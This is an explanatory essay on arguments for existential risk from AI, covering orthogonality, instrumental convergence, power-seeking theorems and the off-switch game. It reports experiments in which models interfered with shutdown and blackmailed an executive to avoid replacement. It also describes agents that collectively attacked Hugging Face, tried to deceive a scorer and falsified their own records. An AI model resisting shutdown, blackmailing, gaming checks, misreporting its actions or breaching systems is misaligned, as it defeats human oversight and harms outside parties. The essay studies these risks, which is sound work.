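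Some mathematical work also supports the view that an intelligent agent could have any goal. Researchers have formally described agents that can pursue whatever goal they are given, but these agents need impossible amounts of computing power, so it remains open whether efficient agents could be equally flexible. If they could not, they would not necessarily be safer. Yudkowsky reports, with some caution about the wording, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals would be stable in a powerful agent that reflects on itself. Goals friendly to humans might not be among them.

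### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept the first only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, and the second only if it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the term changes meaning between the premises in this way, the argument is invalid.

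Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because general intelligence seems to include the ability to reflect on one's goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it becomes hard to see why anyone would lose control of the system. A chess program, however good, deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that more computing power would improve its play. Müller and Cannon regard the ability to do this as a mark of general intelligence.

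Müller and Cannon's main illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who warn of catastrophe suppose that it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, and ask why a system able to see what is relevant would fail to see that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

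Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would usually keep that goal. An agent needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better, and that standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice would produce, and would normally keep its goal. In an exception Häggström describes, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises a mountain of them if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

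This also explains the distinction that Müller and Cannon found arbitrary. A program cannot win while it is turned off, and this is a fact about the world that does not depend on the program's goal. AlphaGo+++ could also consider the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, but would reject it, because for AlphaGo+++ utility means games won. Häggström compares this proposition to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept.

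Häggström's argument is stronger. The abilities that would make a system hard to control, such as foreseeing that someone may turn it off, are abilities to find means to a goal, and the orthogonality thesis is about those abilities. Both premises can therefore use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, provided that it covers acting in the whole world and not just in a board game. The human example also supports Müller and Cannon less than it seems to. Someone who gives up counting sand probably does so because they also care about their friends, their health or being useful, and they judge the counting by these other values.

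Häggström's reply is weaker for agents that have no single, clear goal. He suggests that people change their goals easily because they lack a clear view of their final goals, and he admits "a bit of circularity" in assuming that a superintelligence would have a stable one. Trained neural networks may be more like people in this respect than like a paperclip maximiser. Such a system might well revise its goals as it became more capable, but this would remove the danger only if it revised them towards human welfare, and it would start from whatever mixture of tendencies training had left. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

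### Whether a rational agent would discover morality

Müller and Cannon suspect that their opponents must fall back on relativism, the view that no goal is really better than any other. Yudkowsky denies this. A paperclip maximiser only has to work out how many paperclips each action would produce, which is a factual question. It needs no view about what is right, so its behaviour is not evidence for relativism.

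The moral realist objection is that a sufficiently rational agent would discover objective moral truths and follow them. Häggström points out that this holds only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them is moved to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his defence. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the combination a 12.5 per cent chance.

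The link between moral belief and motivation is the hardest part of the objection to defend. Moral internalism is the view that this link exists, but Yudkowsky notes that its usual modern form is only the view that people who sincerely call something right are partly reporting that it motivates them. The objection needs the much stronger claim that moral truth motivates every being able to understand it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise argues that the objection misunderstands what internalism implies. A system could predict very accurately which actions people would call wrong without itself judging anything to be wrong.

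A moral realist may reply that such a system would not truly understand morality, or would not be fully rational. Bostrom can accept both descriptions. A system could lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires and still be superb at planning, and its power would come from planning.

Some of the objection's appeal comes from experience with people. Dung grants that, other things being equal, we can expect smarter people to reason better about morality, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. But humans share basic social motives, so this pattern among them is weak evidence about a mind that may lack those motives.

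*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against orthogonality without appealing to moral truth. It calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that a mind could develop as a pure reasoner and be given a goal later, but it does not make the resulting values good for anyone else. If the same process produces an AI's intelligence and its values, those values will reflect what the process rewarded, which may be a high score rather than human welfare.

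Even an agent that discovered and followed moral truth might not do what its makers intended. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that humans and AI have "a decent chance" of agreeing on values if moral realism is true, but adds that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whatever its designers wanted. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to humanity.

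### What language models have changed

Most of these arguments predate machines that could hold a sensible conversation about ethics. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, had removed one expected difficulty, that of specifying human values. He distinguished understanding those values from specifying them, which means producing a usable function that rates outcomes as a person would. Getting an AI to care about that function is a further problem. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to fail to understand human values, but he quoted its researchers to show that they had expected specification to be hard.

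One of Barnett's examples was a parable by Yudkowsky, in which someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building but forgets to ask that she be unharmed. Another was a 2017 talk in which Soares described the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which fills a cauldron for Mickey Mouse and then floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Barnett observed that GPT-4, unlike the broom, generally does what users mean, and that it judges outcomes almost as well as an average person. He proposed that developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and treat the answers as an adequate "human value function".

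Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get something that complex into the AI's preferences, not only its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would include them if anyone could build it, but they are not the main problem.

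Other participants discussed consulting a language model. One said that telephoning a random person to ask what is good would also be a short way to specify human values, yet nobody thinks a telephone solves alignment. Another answered that the person would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions. A further comment was that a better model of the world makes both human values and every rival goal easier to pick out, so training must still favour the right goal.

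Barnett is right that developers no longer have to write human values by hand, which is progress on specification. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability so early. But judgement as good as an average person's may not be enough in a function that a powerful system optimises. Reward models are also learned imitations of human judgement, and they failed under strong optimisation in experiments by Gao and colleagues. A language model that rates ordinary plans sensibly could fail in the same way on the strange plans a superintelligence would find.

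A year later, Barnett maintained that fears of AI rigidly pursuing a misspecified goal were misguided when applied to current language models. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues against simply assuming that a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality or instructions, and that language models' moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit badly stated goals. It also concedes that goals may generalise wrongly to some degree in new environments, and that misaligned goals may be hard to detect because a system with them would have reason to hide them.

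Recent tests count against the more hopeful version of this view. Most of the agents in CheatBench cheated often despite clear instructions to work honestly, so understanding the instructions did not reliably control their behaviour. But language models do follow users' intentions in many everyday exchanges, which would be surprising if understanding those intentions had no influence on what they did. One of Yudkowsky's critics asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences without sharing them. Until researchers can read a network's goals from its inner workings, there will be little direct evidence for either answer.

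### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then arguing as though they had shown it to be likely. A footnote in Bostrom's paper does warn that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. Bostrom also remarked that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than human-like values. This is more plausible for goals that programmers write in code than for neural networks trained on human writing.

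*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis more modestly, as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, whether human welfare, the objective moral good or an aversion to power. This is enough to show that intelligence alone does not guarantee that a superintelligence would correct a wrong goal, but not that wrong goals are likely. Most possible arrangements of bricks are heaps, but builders produce houses because they do not arrange bricks at random and can see when a wall is crooked. Developers do not choose goals at random either, though they are much worse than builders at seeing what they have made.

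Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting a possibility between full orthogonality and the Tall Order. A superintelligence that revised its goals might settle on one of a limited number of end points, some much better for people than others. Greater intelligence would then correct some wrong goals and make others worse, and alignment would mean starting the system close enough to a good end point.

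## Why an agent with a wrong goal might resist correction and seek resources

People who noticed that a machine had a wrong goal would try to switch it off or change the goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an advanced AI system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and its goal, improve its own abilities and acquire resources, because these would help it achieve that goal. On his account, the machine would have a reason to resist correction even if nobody had programmed it to value its own survival, though some have argued that it would not.

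Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom found the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns without any urge to, because not filing would cause trouble that interfered with other things they want. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that very different AI agents would share some subgoals for the same kind of reason, because those subgoals would help them achieve their other goals.

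### The value of staying switched on

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing a task and 0 to failing. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes, and it can rule this out by giving up 0.01 of value. If it does nothing, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it prevents the shutdown, its expected value is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The agent does better by interfering even though it assigns no value to survival itself, and this is true whether the task is curing a disease or making paperclips. In general, the agent does better by interfering whenever the value it gives up is less than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value that shutdown would lose.

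The result holds only if the agent's goal is about the future. A system that aims only to give the best answer to the question in front of it loses nothing if somebody switches it off tomorrow. The length of the task matters for the same reason. If the chance of shutdown is 10 per cent a day, it is about 0.007 per cent over a one-minute task, and removing so small a risk would not justify giving up 0.01. Over a thirty-day task the chance is about 96 per cent, so an agent that took no precautions would almost certainly fail.

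The agent must also be able to prevent the shutdown and know that it can. If something reduced the value of interfering by 0.2, to 0.80, perhaps because people were watching closely, the agent would do better to carry on working. Good security can therefore make a misaligned agent behave well. Bostrom warned against relying on this good behaviour, because it would change as soon as the agent expected to achieve more by other means.

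Finally, the calculation assumes that the task fails if the agent is off. Suppose instead that a replacement with the same goal would finish the job 95 times out of 100. The risk of shutdown then lowers the chance that the job gets done by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is less than the 0.01 lost by preventing shutdown. For this reason, Bostrom thought that software, which can easily be copied, might have less reason to protect itself than to protect its goal. A successor with a different goal would not help, so the agent has most reason to resist a change to its goal. This is a problem for correcting a system by retraining, which would have to change that goal.

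Bostrom allowed that an agent might sometimes change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, for example, so that others would trust it enough to make deals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing good means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. The calculation above also assumes that an action promotes a goal by making success more probable, which is disputed. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and questions whether existing accounts can support the more frightening conclusions.

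### Why a modest goal might still require a lot of resources

Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything, so Bostrom expected a superintelligence without rivals to keep acquiring them. With advanced enough technology, this would take little effort, because the agent could launch a single spacecraft that built copies of itself, and the copies could collect resources from other stars.

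Limiting the goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specifications. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximised expected value would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Even a small downside can make it stop. An agent that is already 99.99 per cent sure can gain at most 0.0001 of the value of success from further checking, so it will stop if the downside of another check is greater than that.

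Bostrom added that acquiring resources is often not worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather and use them easily, or that has equally powerful competitors. His argument for unlimited acquisition therefore applies mainly to an agent already far ahead of everyone else.

### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. They define the power of a state s as

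POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the total discounted reward the best policy can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. The fraction at the front rescales the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the average ability to achieve goals from a given state.

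Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4, so power increases with the number of options.

These figures depend on treating all states alike. If the agent were rewarded only for being off, the off state would have the most power. So Turner and colleagues based their theorem on a symmetry, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and these states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. The off state has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders. An agent that maximizes its long-run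 average reward would therefore avoid shutdown in the other 18, or three quarters of the cases.

The general result applies when one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. For any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it better not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

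Turner and colleagues proved this only for optimal policies, and they acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they outperform people. They expect the main conclusions to apply to trained systems too, but have not proved that they do. A trained system may not even be maximising its reward function. The agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, for example, was not following an optimal policy for the reward its designers had chosen. The theorem also does not cover effects on other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, this happens.

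Arguments about optimal policies do not automatically apply to trained ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training may reward power-seeking by accident, because training rewards useful results and gaining power often leads to them. Developers could penalise power-seeking whenever they saw it, but this might teach the system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody was monitoring it. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that language models trained to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. This makes it plausible that trained systems would seek power, though a system that seizes power in a game that rewards doing so is doing what its trainers asked.

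### From useful to pursued

David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three claims that writers on AI risk often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim. Thorstad gives the example that money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them rob banks. Most people don't because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare, and an AI with several goals might limit its pursuit of power for similar reasons.

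Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it values the welfare of people elsewhere at least a little. This is a good reply to the idea that every agent will try to conquer the others, but it is less reassuring about an agent whose goal leaves out human welfare entirely, like the incomplete proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied.

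In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what someone could predict about a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, without knowing anything about what she wants. He assigns each way the world could turn out a random desirability for Sia, independent of the others, and then asks which choices would be rational for her.

For any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone. When there are three or more acts, Sia is biased towards those that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over them, so it tends to fall in the middle and is less likely to be the best than the value of an act with a certain outcome. In one of Gallow's examples the bias is weak, and Sia chooses the three available acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The bias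 might even favour shutdown, because the survival of a new and disruptive agent could make the future harder to predict.

Gallow also found biases towards preserving desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He found none towards self-improvement, technology or resources, and concluded that the biases at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. He points out that seeking something has drawbacks as well as benefits. For example, a Sia who wanted only to bring somebody a quart of milk as quickly as possible would gain nothing by hoarding resources first.

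One reply to Gallow is that no developer would train an AI to have random desires. With random desires, how much an agent values one world is unrelated to how much it values another, even if the two differ in a single detail. A goal such as earning profits or scoring well on tests ranks an enormous number of worlds by one feature, and money, time and computing power help increase that feature in most situations. Such goals bring back much of the convergence that Gallow did not find, but the reply has to assume that AI systems will have goals of this kind. It therefore doesn't refute Gallow's main point, that nobody can establish the danger without assumptions about AI systems' goals.

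In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. A fortune may be worth more than a seat in parliament to one agent and less to another. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because complete control makes almost any goal easier to achieve. On this view, the claim is least useful for predicting the behavior of the systems people can study now.

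Thorstad also criticises the theorem itself. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the small example above, replacing the off state with 100 Dreamland states would give 103 possible end states, 100 of them harmless. By the same counting argument, the agent would now go to Dreamland under most reward functions. Either adding such states is an easy remedy for developers, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and we could infer little about its behaviour from the number of states. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer.

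He is right that counting states is a poor guide to motivation, but the argument for resisting shutdown does not depend on counting. An agent with a goal about the outside world achieves no more of that goal in Dreamland than it does when switched off, so the comparison between 0.90 and 0.99 still applies.

Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranging reward functions reveals little about what a particular agent will do. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could swap the values he gives these acts, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. An AI with imperfect training data and some capacity for moral learning might be equally unlikely to prefer harming humanity to being switched off. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but replied that it may be hard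 to find a reward function that doesn't encourage dangerous power-seeking. How hard it is depends on how training works, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### The off-switch game

The calculation at the start assumed that the agent was sure what it should achieve. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that is unsure. It tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

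Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth +1 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6. The robot prefers to keep the off switch because the human's decision gives it information about its own goal.

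Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e. This is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. In general, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only to a human who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself. More accurate human judgement would therefore make the robot defer in more cases. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident while the human errs 10 per cent of the time.

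| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.75 | Defer |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 | Act |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | Act |

A robot that is certain of its goal defers only to a human who never errs. When somebody reaches for the off switch, such a robot learns nothing about what it should do, and the attempt is only an obstacle to its goal. An ill-defined goal therefore does not produce the same caution as uncertainty about the goal. The instructions may be vague to the people who wrote them, but the machine may have settled on something definite and wrong. A paperclip maximiser could be uncertain about the price of steel or the strength of its enemies and still be certain that paperclips are what matters.

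A robot should not always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also found that a robot made more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less useful work, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes the need for a robot to be unsure enough to allow correction but sure enough to be useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by Milli and colleagues that, when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that simply obeys. The benefit disappears if the robot has misunderstood those preferences.

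### When the robot has learned all it can

A more serious objection is that the robot may not need the human's decision. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that an AI uncertain about its ideal goal may do better to observe people until it has learned the goal, then pursue it without letting them interfere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their model, the robot's only source of information is the human's use of the switch. With other sources, the robot might have reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

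This could happen with the numbers above. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch and study the human's past behaviour, which would reduce the expected value by 0.02 but let it judge the action correctly 95 per cent of the time. The expected value would then be 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.53, so the robot would prefer this to deferring, even though it remained uncertain and still aimed to do what was best for the human.

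If the designers had made a mistake in how the robot interprets human behaviour, more evidence could make it confident of a wrong goal, and it would stop deferring just when people most needed to correct it. Defenders of the approach can reply that a robot that has learned what people want no longer needs an off switch, but this assumes that its way of learning reliably leads to the right answer. Uncertainty therefore gives people time to correct a machine, but its designers still have to specify what it should learn.

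Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to being switched off, which Soares and colleagues tried in 2015 by adjusting its goal. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent that did not care whether it disabled the switch or switched itself off, so it had no reason to leave the decision to people.

### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether language models would allow a shutdown that interrupted their work. While solving simple math problems, the models received notice that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow it, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100.

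Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the interference disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade then found in a larger study of 13 models that clearer instructions usually reduced interference, but some models still interfered, and in some conditions the rate reached 97 per cent.

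These results fit better with a goal of finishing the task, which shutdown would have prevented, than with a desire to survive. The ambiguity in the instructions explains much of the behaviour, but the behaviour is still relevant to an argument about ill-defined goals. The instructions did not specify whether finishing the task or allowing shutdown mattered more, and some models put the task first. Clarifying the instructions worked because Rajamanoharan and Nanda already knew which conflict to look for.

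Anthropic tested a more elaborate situation in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they handled email on their own. In one scenario, the emails contained an executive's plan to replace the model and compromising information about his private life. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

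Anthropic varied the scenario to find out what caused the blackmail. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the company's plans and the model's assigned goal could be enough. When the replacement would share the model's goal, misbehaviour became much less common but did not disappear. An agent that cared only about the goal would have no reason to resist such a replacement, so concern for the goal seems to explain only part of the behaviour. The rest may reflect something like self-preservation, or simply the many stories in the training data about machines that fight to survive.

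Anthropic acknowledged that the setting was artificial. It had closed off gentler options and made the compromising information so prominent that using it may have seemed to be the point of the exercise. It also said that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This is evidence against the explanation that models were playing along with an obvious test, because they should then have blackmailed more often when they thought it was a test. But the high rates still show only what models can do when an experimenter leaves them few alternatives.

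### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as staged, because nobody designed the situation to tempt the agents into it. At the time, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software weaknesses. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that many of the agents involved had impossible tasks, which was an unintentional flaw in the test. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model".

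Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one declined because the activity was malicious.

According to METR, the agents shared the goal of getting a passing score on tasks they could not do. They assumed that the scoring program would check whether they had reached their answers legitimately, and most of their collective work went into finding ways to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

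The agents also tried to change the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they successfully falsified something, always in small ways. A few agents coordinated the others, and one sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Because the results would help the group, some agents took part in experiments that might have made them fail their own tasks.

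METR's evidence has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. The material did not capture all of the activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report indicates otherwise. OpenAI also published its own account, based partly on METR's work, which METR did not check. METR inferred the motive largely from the written reasoning and messages of the agents it was investigating, and written reasoning is useful but imperfect evidence of what controls a model's behaviour.

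If METR is right about the motive, the incident is a real, small-scale case of instrumental convergence. A narrow goal led agents to seek information, allies, access to other people's computers and control over the records humans might use to judge them, without anyone needing to give them a desire for these things. But what they sought was closely tied to the score, and nothing in METR's account of the motive suggests that they wanted power for general use. The incident also gives little evidence about resistance to shutdown. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the activity then declined.

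The agents were willing to risk their own scores for the group, which is hard to explain if each was simply maximising one fixed goal. They may have learned habits of teamwork in training, or treated the group's success as their own. A developer predicting their behaviour from the score alone would have expected cheating, but probably not that hundreds of agents would cooperate in it.

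## From a misaligned agent to an existential catastrophe

The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a bad goal by breaking into other people's computers, but humanity kept control of its future. To cause a permanent loss of that control, a misaligned agent would also need more ability than the people and machines opposing it, and ways to act on the world outside its own computer. People would also have to fail to correct it in time.

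### Ability, access and correction

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) worries about AI systems that need not be superintelligent. They have to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and have a reasonably accurate idea of what gaining power would let them do. A common argument that ability matters is that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. They also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will control much of how AI develops.

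A system without a body could still act by paying people, persuading them or threatening them. It might gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful services. People are also giving AI systems access for their own reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that by September 2026 agents were answering emails, doing market research and negotiating contracts, though they still made errors. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the newspaper that people increasingly delegate even decisions about whom to kill in a war.

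Carlsmith thinks people may be able to correct misaligned systems before they cause a catastrophe. He expects smaller failures first, such as systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and these could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans. But correction could fail if AI improved faster than people could learn from their mistakes, or if safe systems cost more or did less than risky ones, since careful developers would then fall behind. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until resisting people was worth the risk.

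The summer of 2026 was a partial test, in which correction began late, after the attack on Hugging Face. Senators from both parties questioned the company. SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that any of them could stop on its own.

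### Takeover and gradual loss of influence

In a takeover, a system or group of cooperating systems gains enough power that people can no longer remove it. Most of the process might look like ordinary business, because a capable system would have reason to avoid open conflict until it expected to win. It might deliberately harm people who threatened its plans or competed with it for resources, or neglect what they need to live, such as food, water and a habitable climate. It could also leave people alive but permanently powerless.

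Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a slower route that needs neither a hostile AI nor a sudden leap in ability. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, companies and governments could do well without most people, who would lose the bargaining power their labour gave them. Losses in one area would make others worse, since a company that no longer needed workers could still spend money to influence the law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version that ends with people losing the jobs that supported them and being unable to afford basic necessities.

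Every AI system in this scenario might do exactly what its owner asked. The catastrophe would result from the owners' goals, such as profit or national security, which leave out most of what people care about. These goals did limited harm as long as achieving them required other people's cooperation. Aligning each AI system with its owner would therefore not prevent this kind of catastrophe, and might speed it up.

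The slow route also has a weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI continues to progress without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might instead cause political upheaval that interrupts this progress, and people would have years to vote for something else. But each step would benefit somebody, and people usually find it harder to organise against a slow loss than against an attack.

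### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column below shows what the overall probability would be if the premise in that row were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

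| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build such systems | 0.65 | 65% | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 52% | 6.4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 0.40 | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 13.5% | 7.9% |
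| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 0.40 | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% | 5.4% |

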